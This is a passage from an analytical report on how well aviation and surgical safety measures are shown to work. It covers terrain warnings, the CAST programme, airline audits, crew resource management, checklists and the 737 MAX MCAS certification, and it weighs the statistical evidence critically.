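| 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A320 family before the A320neo | 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

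The later 737s and the A320 family have almost the same accident rate, although Airbus puts them in different generations. The rates for the two groups of third-generation 737s differ more than threefold. Comparing the later 737s with the A320 is a little unfair to Airbus, because the A320 entered service about ten years before the 737-600 and more of its flights took place when flying was more dangerous. Even so, the later 737s have a similar accident rate without Airbus's kind of flight-envelope protection, so this technology seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between generations.

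Flight-envelope protection probably explains some of the improvement in fourth-generation aircraft, because it should mainly prevent loss of control, and that type of accident fell the most. Fatal accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway fell less, by 60%. Airbus credits technology for that fall too, but it might partly reflect better airlines and longer runways.

The 87% fall in terrain collisions is harder to interpret because Airbus averages over each generation's whole history. Second-generation jets made most of their flights decades earlier, when all navigation aids were worse.

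Better aircraft also result partly from standardization, because an improved design reaches every airline that buys it, whether or not the airline has good engineers. Fly-by-wire is now standard on most new jets, but Airbus, Boeing and Embraer each build their own systems, so a software fault in one manufacturer's system won't necessarily exist in another's.

### Terrain warnings: before and after a mandate

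Terrain collisions were once the leading cause of fatal accidents among large airlines worldwide, according to *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Older warning devices measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, which gave crews little notice of a mountainside ahead. The newer Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and sounds an alarm if the flight path leads into the ground. The FAA required TAWS in a rule issued in 2000, and airlines had until March 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft.

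US airlines had 11 terrain collisions between 1987 and 2000, which made up about a fifth of the risk of dying on a US flight. Boeing counts one fatal terrain collision by a large jet worldwide in 2016–2025, and none by a North American airline. The FAA wrote in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) that the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) was among the technologies that had virtually eliminated this risk in US passenger flying.

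Terrain collisions could have fallen after the mandate because of improvements that were making every kind of accident rarer. Comparing them with loss-of-control accidents provides a rough check, since better management or maintenance should have reduced both, while a terrain alarm would do little to prevent loss of control. Flight Safety Foundation (2009), a non-profit group, reported that loss of control had overtaken terrain collisions as the leading killer in commercial jets. For 2016–2025, Boeing counts six fatal loss-of-control accidents and one terrain collision. This difference suggests that something aimed specifically at terrain collisions worked.

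Besides TAWS, airlines got better cockpit maps, and the Flight Safety Foundation distributed more than 40,000 copies of a training kit on approach and landing accidents. The accident counts don't show how much each of the three helped. But airlines shared all of them, so the counts are still fairly good evidence that spreading good practices across the industry saved lives. Planes still sometimes fly into the ground, though. IATA reports that a turboprop did so in the region of the former Soviet Union in 2025, killing 48 people.

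The mandate also gave many crews the same new problem. TAWS sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots began to take the alarms less seriously. An airline looking only at its own false alarms might have dismissed them as bad luck. According to the FAA, analysts found the pattern in a pooled database of reports and flight data, to which operators responsible for 99% of US airline flights contribute. They worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, and reports of them fell after the industry adopted two remedies. Pooling data made it easier to find a weakness common to many operators without waiting for a crash.

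### How the United States arrived at an 83% fall

The two remedies came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions. Its best-known claim is that the fatality risk of US commercial flying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

CAST began after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents from July 1994 to January 1997, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007). Teams of specialists reconstructed past accidents step by step and listed anything that might have prevented them. They then scored each idea for its likely effect and for whether airlines could afford it, fit it into their operations and carry it out in time. The first team studied ten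 terrain collisions and produced 106 ideas. By October 2007, CAST had turned the best ideas from all its teams into 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains the measure that CAST uses. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and an accident that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight is then

fatality risk = (sum of the shares of people on board killed) / (number of flights)

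Between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone on board or destroyed the aircraft. Together these were equivalent to the loss of 43.9 full aircraft over about 118 million flights, or one per 2.7 million flights.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure.

| Measure | Comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 1994–1996 with the three years to 2007 | 63% |
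| CAST's model of what its projects would prevent | Past accidents with and without the projects, 2007 | 73% |
| Fatality risk | 1998 with 2008 | 83% |
| Deaths per year | 1994–1996 with the three years to 2007 | 89% |

The first and last rows come from the US Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, which reports that the FAA missed its 80% goal. By 2007 the fatal accident rate was 0.22 per million departures, more than twice the target of 0.10. Deaths fell further than accidents, from an average of 266 a year to 28.

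The 73% is a different kind of estimate, based on CAST analysts' judgement of how much each project would have reduced the risk of each of the old accidents. They gave more weight to accidents that killed a larger share of those on board. The result would have been the same even if US airlines had crashed more often in the meantime. Matthews's article nevertheless opens by presenting it as a decline that had already happened.

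The 83% figure appeared in the nomination that won CAST the 2008 Collier Trophy, an aviation award. The airlines' trade association submitted the nomination, according to NASA, a member of CAST. The FAA has often repeated the figure without explaining how it was calculated. It can't be a simple comparison of the two years, because *Table 2-9* from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics shows one death on US airlines in 1998 and three in 2008. It presumably compares averages over several years, in which case the result depends heavily on the years chosen. There were 380 deaths in 1996 and 52 in 2009.

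A safety programme that starts after unusually bad years will often look successful, because the next few years are likely to be closer to average. US airline deaths had already fallen to eight in 1997 and one in 1998. CAST received its first team's analysis in November 1998, so its projects can't have caused that drop.

The improvement lasted, however, so luck doesn't explain everything. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) report *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, which together were equivalent to losing everyone on board 13.9 full aircraft. Compared with 1987–2000, accidents per year fell by about half, and full-aircraft equivalents per year fell by about 80%. The average share of people on board killed in an accident fell from 57% to 21%. We would expect this if the industry had dealt with its deadliest kinds of accident first, as CAST set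 out to do, but more survivable cabins and faster rescue could have had the same effect.

The FAA usually gives CAST only part of the credit for the 83% reduction in risk. *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) attributes the reduction to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Elsewhere the same document says, less accurately, that CAST used a cooperative approach to reduce the risk by 83%. CAST's projects against loss of control ranged from pilot training and standard operating procedures to the design of new aircraft, so even a precise estimate of CAST's effect would not isolate the effect of shared procedures.

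GAO had warned in 2000 that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular measure worked, so each project needed its own indicator, such as how often a certain kind of engine failure occurred. Five teams had begun implementing measures under the FAA's wider safety programme, but only one had such an indicator.

The FAA's overall measure had a similar problem. In 2006 the agency narrowly missed its annual target of 0.18 fatal accidents per million departures, recording 0.20. FlightGlobal quoted FAA administrator Marion Blakey as saying that the rate was already so low that it was becoming harder to improve, and that the agency would look for new ways to measure progress. Starting in fiscal year 2008, the FAA replaced the fatal accident rate with deaths per 100 million people on board, according to its *FY09 Portfolio of Goals*. There are good reasons to count deaths, but changing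 the measure after missing targets makes the agency's progress harder to judge.

The 83% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what CAST achieved, because it includes the effects of everything that changed in those ten years, including luck returning to normal.

### Audited and unaudited airlines

Comparing airlines in the same year keeps changes over time from affecting the result. In 2025, airlines on the IOSA registry, which lists those that have passed IATA's common safety audit, had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for all other airlines.

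According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), IOSA airlines fly mainly jets, while airlines off the registry fly mainly turboprops. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03.

In an extreme case, aircraft type could account for almost the whole gap. IATA's figures imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights in 2025 and about 8.2 million flights by airlines not on the registry. If those airlines had flown all the turboprops, and each kind of aircraft had its average accident rate at every airline, they would have had 2.4 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.0 for IOSA airlines, even if the audit had no effect.

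That calculation goes too far. Some IOSA airlines do fly turboprops, and the average for turboprops may be high partly because weaker airlines fly them. It's better to compare airlines that fly the same kind of aircraft. IATA members are a reasonable stand-in for audited airlines, since every member that can take the audit is on the registry.

| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | IATA members | All airlines |
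|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Turboprops | 1.16 | 3.70 |

Members make most of the world's jet flights, so their low accident rate brings down the average for all airlines. The figures imply that non-members' jets had very roughly 1.6 accidents per million flights, about twice the members' rate. The mix of aircraft therefore explains some of the difference between audited and unaudited airlines, but apparently not all of it.

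The remaining difference could still have little to do with the audit. An airline that applies probably already has money, capable managers and a competent national regulator. The audit also keeps out airlines that can't meet its standard, so airlines on the registry would have a better record than the rest of the industry even if none of them had changed anything to pass. The registry would still help a passenger or an insurer choose between airlines, but it would not show that common standards make airlines safer.

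There are too few fatal accidents to show whether the IOSA audit makes airlines safer, and a single year's figures can be misleading. IATA calculates fatality risk in much the same way as CAST. For airlines not on the IOSA registry, the risk was 0.45 per million flights in 2025 but zero in 2024, when every death on board was on an IOSA airline.

A more convincing study would follow the same airlines before and after they joined the registry, and compare them over the same years with similar airlines that joined later. This would remove the effect of any lasting differences between good and bad airlines. The study would also need to adjust for aircraft type, region and fleet age. Its results could still be misleading if airlines tend to join just after hiring better managers, who might have improved safety without the audit.

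### Countries under the same international rules

Almost every country has signed the Chicago Convention and takes part in the same system of ICAO standards, but their safety records are very different. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In 2018–2022, the risk in each of these tiers was about one death per 80 million boardings. In the third tier, which contains every other country, it was about one per 2.2 million, or 36.5 times the risk in the first.

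Part of this gap arises because Barnett assigns countries to tiers by their safety records, so an unlucky country may land in a lower tier than it deserves. The top tiers also had only 153 passenger deaths between them in five years, and 123 of those came from the crash of one China Eastern Airlines flight in 2022. Without that crash, the third tier would look far worse by comparison.

A gap this large is still unlikely to be mostly luck or sorting, which suggests that common rules alone don't produce equal safety. Countries in the third tier are subject to the same ICAO standards, and their airlines buy many of the same aircraft types. But these countries often lack ground equipment and the money and staff to apply the standards. TR News, a transportation research magazine, inferred from an earlier set of accident data that a mature infrastructure with several layers of backup is a key element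 of safety. Its example was the United States, where radar covers the whole country and controllers get a warning if an aircraft descends too low.

The Chicago Convention sets a common rule that governments must investigate accidents and report on them, but governments often don't follow it. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, with 78% completed in North America and 19% in Africa. When a report never appears, other airlines can't learn from the accident, even if they fly the same aircraft.

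Third-tier countries also halved their death risk in the latest period, so they are improving about as fast as the leaders. Barnett considers this an achievement, but notes that countries that start behind could in theory catch up by copying what already works elsewhere. They haven't caught up, which suggests that good practice spreads more slowly than written rules.

If countries that apply more of the standards checked in ICAO's audits of governments have fewer accidents, wealth may be part of the reason. It probably raises both a country's audit score and its spending on radar, runways and new aircraft. Tracking one country's accident rate as its score improves would be more informative than comparing countries, though many countries have almost no accidents to study.

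Boeing's regional figures show how severe that difficulty is. From 2016 to 2025, airlines from Western and Central Africa had 23 accidents per million jet flights, by far the highest rate of any region and about 36 times the rate in Asia and the Pacific. They also had the lowest fatal accident rate in the world, because none of their 12 accidents killed anyone. They made only about half a million jet flights in those ten years.

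### Why a good record says little about rare shared failures

The more widely an industry adopts a practice, the harder it is to measure its effect. Once every large jet has a terrain alarm, there are no similar jets without one to compare them with. The best evidence therefore tends to come from the years when only some airlines had adopted a measure, or from hazards that only that measure targets.

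One advantage of accident totals over studies of a single measure is that they include both the harm from shared faults and the benefit from shared improvements. Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 include both 737 MAX crashes, yet the fatal accident rate still fell by 60% from the decade before. Improvements from all sources outweighed any harm from shared faults in those years.

But a rate averaged over a decade mostly reflects ordinary accidents, which happen to one aircraft at a time. We can learn very little from it about a fault that might bring down aircraft across the whole industry. Nothing like that happened in the 58 years from 1968 to 2025. If the chance were 5% a year, the industry would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through those years unharmed (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05). The risk is therefore probably not much higher than that, but we can't tell from the record whether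 it is 1% a year or one in a million. In the earlier example, a hundred airlines shared one fault, and all of them crashed in 1% of years. That industry would have a 56% chance of going 58 years without a crash.

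## Studies of crew training and checklists

Accident totals reflect newer aircraft, better maps and luck as well as crew training. Researchers can measure the effect of training more directly by testing crews before and after a course, or by sitting behind them in the cockpit and writing down what they do.

Salas and colleagues (2006), in *Does crew resource management training work?*, reviewed 28 published evaluations of CRM training and sorted the findings into D. L. Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation. Reactions are what trainees think of the course. Learning covers what they know and believe afterwards, such as whether a first officer should question a captain. Behaviour is what they then do in a simulator or at work. Organizational results are what the employer wanted from the course, which for an airline mainly means fewer accidents.

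A course can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Pilots may enjoy a seminar and learn little, or agree that first officers should speak up and still keep quiet beside an impatient captain. Crews may also learn a new behaviour thoroughly and be no safer, as happened when airlines taught a poor way of recovering from a stall. People usually justify CRM by saying it prevents accidents, according to a paper published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), but evaluations have mostly measured reactions, learning and behaviour.

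### Crews before and after CRM training

The most useful summary is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 evaluations of CRM. Studies use different scales, so a meta-analysis converts their results to a standard effect size, often this one:

d = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) / standard deviation

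If scores follow a bell curve, d = 1 means that the average trained person does better than about 84% of untrained people.

O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of sixteen studies of crew training. Trainees liked the courses, rating them about 4 out of 5. O'Connor's team found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but did not analyse accidents. With so few studies, the averages can change a good deal when new ones appear.

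O'Connor and colleagues also urged researchers to publish the figures needed to calculate effect sizes. If studies with disappointing results are more likely to omit those figures or go unpublished, the average effects are too high. Assessors can also inflate the averages if they know which crews took the course and mark them generously.

Salas and colleagues reviewed studies of CRM training in aviation, shipping, medicine, nuclear power and offshore oil. They found that trainees generally liked the training but that the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. The average effect could still be large even if some courses achieved little. They could not tell whether CRM had made any of these industries safer, and a 2001 review by some of the same researchers had reached the same conclusion.

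### Accident records before and after the first CRM rules

Rudari and colleagues, students at Purdue University, tried to measure the effect on accidents directly. They made a list of keywords from current CRM theory and searched for them in the probable causes of US accidents and incidents from 1960 to 2013. They counted the matches for each year and divided by the number of commercial departures.

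They then used segmented regression, which fits a straight line to the years before a change in policy and tests whether the line jumps or bends afterwards. For one policy that starts in year T, the equation is

rate = a + bt + cD + eD(t − T)

where t is the year and D is 0 before the policy and 1 after it. The jump is c and the change in slope is e. The students divided the record into three periods, before 1990, from 1990 to 1998, and from 1999 on.

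The rate of events related to crew resource management (CRM) rose for decades and kept rising after the first CRM rules, peaking in 1997 at 10.11 per million departures before later falling. The students concluded that CRM policy had a significant effect, but they used a threshold of p < 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They suggest that airlines initially complied with the rules but took years to apply the training in practice. That may be true, but if the delay can be any length, almost any later decline could be credited to the policy.

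Changes in how investigators wrote their reports could produce the same pattern. In the 1960s, investigators had no CRM vocabulary to describe a first officer who said nothing while the captain made a mistake. After United 173 and the 1979 NASA workshop, they had both the terms and a reason to look for such failures. A keyword search would then find more cases each year even if crews behaved no differently.

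Most of the events must also have been minor. For every million flights between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had about 0.65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, a small fraction of the students' peak rate. The number of minor events in a database depends on who reports them and which ones investigators pursue. If either changed after 1997, the rate could have fallen for reasons unrelated to crews. It could also have fallen because accidents of all kinds were becoming rarer.

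A better study would have readers who don't know the dates classify the old reports using one definition of a CRM failure. It would also track accidents that CRM could hardly prevent, such as those caused by metal fatigue, to see whether they also became less common over the same period. Without those checks, the Purdue series, including its rise in the 1990s, is weak evidence about whether CRM prevents accidents.

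### How crews use checklists

Checklists are easier to study than teamwork because an observer can see whether a pilot picks up the card. For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They described in detail what crews did but did not calculate error rates.

Some pilots touched the card without taking it from its slot and recited the list from memory. Others called out several items at once and got several answers back. Many answered as soon as they heard an item, before looking at the switch, and in some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up to check the answer. Two of the six crews that Degani watched on the Boeing 757 skipped the in-flight checklists on one short leg. In both cases the first officer was flying and the captain should have read the list,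 but neither first officer mentioned it, although CRM is supposed to teach junior pilots to speak up in this situation.

A pilot can look at a switch without seeing how it is set. Many of the pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some time looked at a wrongly set control and seen it as correct. A pilot who has found the flap lever in the right place on hundreds of flights expects to find it there again, and a quick glance may only confirm that expectation. In August 1988, Delta Flight 1141 crashed just after take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps. On the cockpit recording, a crew member gives the correct checklist reply for the flaps less than a second after the question.

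*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) measured how often airline crews deviate from written procedures. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and wrote down every deviation, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight, and 194 of them involved checklists.

| What the crew did | Times on 60 flights |
|---|---|
| Went straight to the list instead of first setting up the controls from memory | 48 |
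| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Skipped an item, shortened or misworded the reply, or did not call the list complete | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 |

The most common deviation is to start with the checklist instead of first setting the controls from memory. The checklist covers only the most important of those controls, so a pilot who starts with it skips the rest. Each item on the list also gets one check instead of two.

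These numbers are small for the number of chances for error. One of the airlines had 197 items on its normal checklists, and a crew can get each item wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% per opportunity. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate that operators in nuclear power stations make one error in 100 items on a plain paper list, and three in 1,000 if they tick off each item. The errors were unevenly spread across flights. Berman saw no more than two checklist deviations on about half of the flights, but 13 on one. Crews that made many deviations before take-off tended to make many afterwards, which suggests that some crews followed the shared procedures much more closely than others.

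Crews rarely corrected these deviations. They caught 14% of those involving checklists and 6% of those involving monitoring, which is the duty to keep watching the aircraft and the other pilot. When monitoring, captains caught 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers caught 12% of the captain's. The data don't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up about fewer of them. Either way, the difference in rank that CRM was meant to overcome still seemed to matter in 2005–2008, long after the training had become compulsory for US airlines.

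One observer made all these judgements, so nobody could compare them with a second observer's. He inferred where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. The crews knew he was there and may have been more careful than usual.

### When two checks fail together

Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a badly configured system.

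Several safeguards can fail on the same flight. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization switch on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed the switch when they set up the cockpit, during the checklist before engine start, and during the checklist after take-off. They mistook the warning for a different one and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

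The same two people made all three checks and probably expected the same thing each time, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. If each check had a 1% chance of missing the switch and the checks failed independently, all three would miss it only once in a million flights. Repeating a safeguard adds little protection against a cause that affects every copy, as with the three engines that one maintenance team left without O-rings. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch the omission.

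Better checklist design can make the second check more independent of the first. Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots reply with the actual reading instead of "set" or "checked", because a pilot can say "checked" without looking. They also recommended checking the most critical items early, before interruptions become likely. According to Dismukes and Berman, many airlines used this guidance to revise their checklists, so a study of one airline's crews improved practice at others.

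Degani and Wiener did not want every airline to use the same checklist, and they doubted that anyone could write a single national one, because airlines organize work such as refuelling differently and crews easily forget an item that comes up before they can complete it. Their example suggests that principles of good design may be safer to share than exact wording.

### The surgical checklist: from eight hospitals to a whole province

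Hospitals offer a stronger test of whether such practices save lives, because deaths after surgery are common enough to count. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed.

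*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Within weeks the British health service began a national programme to introduce the checklist, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

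From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. Yet almost all of the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

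The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the operations in the second period. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That rules out an effect close to the WHO study's, in which the odds of death fell by almost half.

### Why Ontario got a different result

Critics mostly blamed the way Ontario had introduced the checklist. Lucian Leape, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Newsday that hospitals have to change their culture and that their leaders have to drive the change. On this view, staff at the first eight hospitals used the checklist as a reason to talk to each other, while many Ontario teams only ticked the boxes to satisfy the ministry.

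Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit. The WHO study had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same months would have looked like effects of the checklist. The halving of deaths was also larger than the combined effect of the checklist's items, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many Ontario hospitals already followed much of the checklist, since the rules had long required staff to confirm a patient's identity and mark the surgical site.

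Ontario's data give the critics little support. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably more enthusiastic about it, did no better than those that adopted it later, though adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm. Almost all the hospitals (97 of 101) ran some kind of training or special programme, but *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2023) describes the province as having had little organized implementation. Both could be true, because one short talk would count as a training programme.

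At a Chilean hospital, the odds of death fell by almost 30%. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, the hospital's account of the results, suggests another explanation, that checklists help most where care has more room to improve. Ontario's overall death rate was low partly because 61% of its patients went home without being admitted. But among admitted patients, the rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than in the WHO study, and it fell only to 1.58%. A low starting rate therefore can't be the whole explanation.

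Norwegian researchers published a stronger test of surgical checklists in 2015, covering 4,475 operations by teams from five specialties in two hospitals. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains the method, a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups adopt the new practice one after another in random order until all of them use it. Until the last group switches, researchers can compare users with non-users in the same months. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, reports that complications fell significantly in the Norwegian trial but deaths did not.

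The trial had a serious flaw. In 25.6% of the operations that should have used the checklist, the team did not comply, and the researchers left those operations out of the results. Urbach and colleagues cite evidence that staff are most likely to omit the checklist when a patient is at high risk, such as in an emergency. Leaving out such patients makes the remaining group look healthier, but the group that used the checklist also included more emergency operations, which would make its results look worse. The non-compliance also makes Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures hard to believe. Nurses usually recorded compliance in both places, but only Ontario's hospitals had to publish theirs.

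South Carolina is the critics' best example of a careful introduction. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation*, describe a voluntary twelve-part programme in which each hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead the work. Deaths fell by 22%, only slightly more than the largest reduction within Ontario's confidence interval. Hospitals that volunteer and find executives to take part may be improving in other ways. Berry and Haynes were not neutral observers, because they had worked on the original WHO study.

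Surgical deaths fell sharply after Scotland introduced the checklist in every acute surgical hospital, which suggests that a national roll-out can work. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, reports a relative fall of 36.6%, based on records of more than five million hospital patients. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a broader safety programme, and how much of the fall it caused is unknown.

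The checklist most likely helps somewhat, but much less than the first study suggested. How much it helps probably depends on whether teams use it to talk to each other, which a regulator can't easily see. A rule can put the checklist in a hundred operating rooms within months, but changing how people use it may take much longer.

### CRM in medicine

CRM courses in hospitals have produced much the same results as in other industries. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute care. Trainees rated the courses 4.25 out of 5. The courses had large effects on behaviour (d = 1.25) and knowledge (d = 1.05), but only a small effect on attitudes (d = 0.22). O'Connor's earlier meta-analysis had found a larger effect on attitudes than on knowledge. Perhaps people don't need to change their minds about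 teamwork before they practise it. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted.

Many of the studies behind such reviews are weak. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) complained that few researchers had watched staff at work. They planned a trial in intensive care that would compare trained units with similar untrained ones a year later. The problem remained in 2020, when *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* reviewed a decade of research. One study in that review trained staff in a children's cardiac unit and reported that they felt more able to work in a resuscitation team. This finding concerns their confidence, not their performance, and the review rated the study's evidence as low quality.

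### Why fewer accidents are so hard to prove

The evidence that CRM changes behaviour is imperfect, but it is much better than the evidence that CRM prevents accidents, mainly because airliners rarely crash.

Suppose a training course halves the risk of a fatal accident, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million flights. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 46 fatal accidents among untrained crews and 23 among trained crews. Each group would have to make about 230 million flights. At the rate they flew between 1987 and 2000, all US airlines together would take about 55 years to make both groups' flights. If the course reduced the risk by a fifth, the study would take more than 400 years. It would also need airlines willing to leave half of their crews untrained, which US rules no longer allow.

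Behaviour is far easier to measure. Crews on the flights Dismukes and Berman observed caught 18% of deviations. If a course raised this to 27%, researchers could detect the change by comparing about 330 deviations by trained crews with 330 by untrained ones. At 15 deviations per flight, that would take 22 flights for each group. They would need more flights in practice because deviations by the same crew are not independent, but an airline could still finish the study in a few months.

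Such a study would show that crews catch more mistakes, but researchers would have to argue separately that this prevents crashes. The usual argument relies on accident reports. Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB study of major airline accidents caused by crew error over 12 years, 84% of which involved a pilot who failed to monitor or to challenge a mistake. Catching those mistakes could plausibly have prevented some of the crashes. But crews also miss most mistakes on ordinary flights that land safely, so investigators would find such lapses before many crashes even if the lapses had not contributed.

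## The Boeing 737 MAX: one flaw approved once and flown by many airlines

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The two airlines had different crews, managers and mechanics, but both were flying the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had entered service in May 2017. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor caused the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

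The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA also invited experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. Their findings are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

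### From larger engines to a single sensor

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing kept the basic 737 design, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and fitted larger engines that burned less fuel. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the new engines higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced extra lift and tended to raise the nose. Without a correction, the MAX might not have met US rules on handling.

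MCAS made the correction by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had already used a version on a military tanker. On the MAX, engineers first meant it for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. Flight tests then showed that the plane behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS that would also work at low speed. The stabilizer has less effect in slower air and must move further, so the most MCAS could turn it in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5.

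The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, starting again five seconds after a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up. After a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether this repeated activation was a safety problem. According to the House committee, a colleague thought it was not, although a pilot who fought MCAS might over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This is roughly what happened in both crashes.

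A component with decades of safe service can become dangerous when new software relies on it. Earlier 737s had the same sensors as the MAX but no MCAS. A faulty sensor could set off alarms on those aircraft, but on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the stabilizer. When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, the FAA's rules require it to check the changes and anything the changes affect. The sensors were in neither group. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also check the old parts on which a change depends.

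### A safety assessment that stopped too early

Regulators limit failures rated "catastrophic" to one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. The limit for failures rated "hazardous" is usually about one in ten million. If Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

Boeing used the hazardous rating. It also assumed only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself could then fail much more often and still meet the limit:

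10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

This meant that a failure rate of one in 10,000 was good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers do not normally use it to show that a system is reliable enough. The figure was especially unsuitable once a false reading could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb.

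The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment when MCAS became stronger at low speed.

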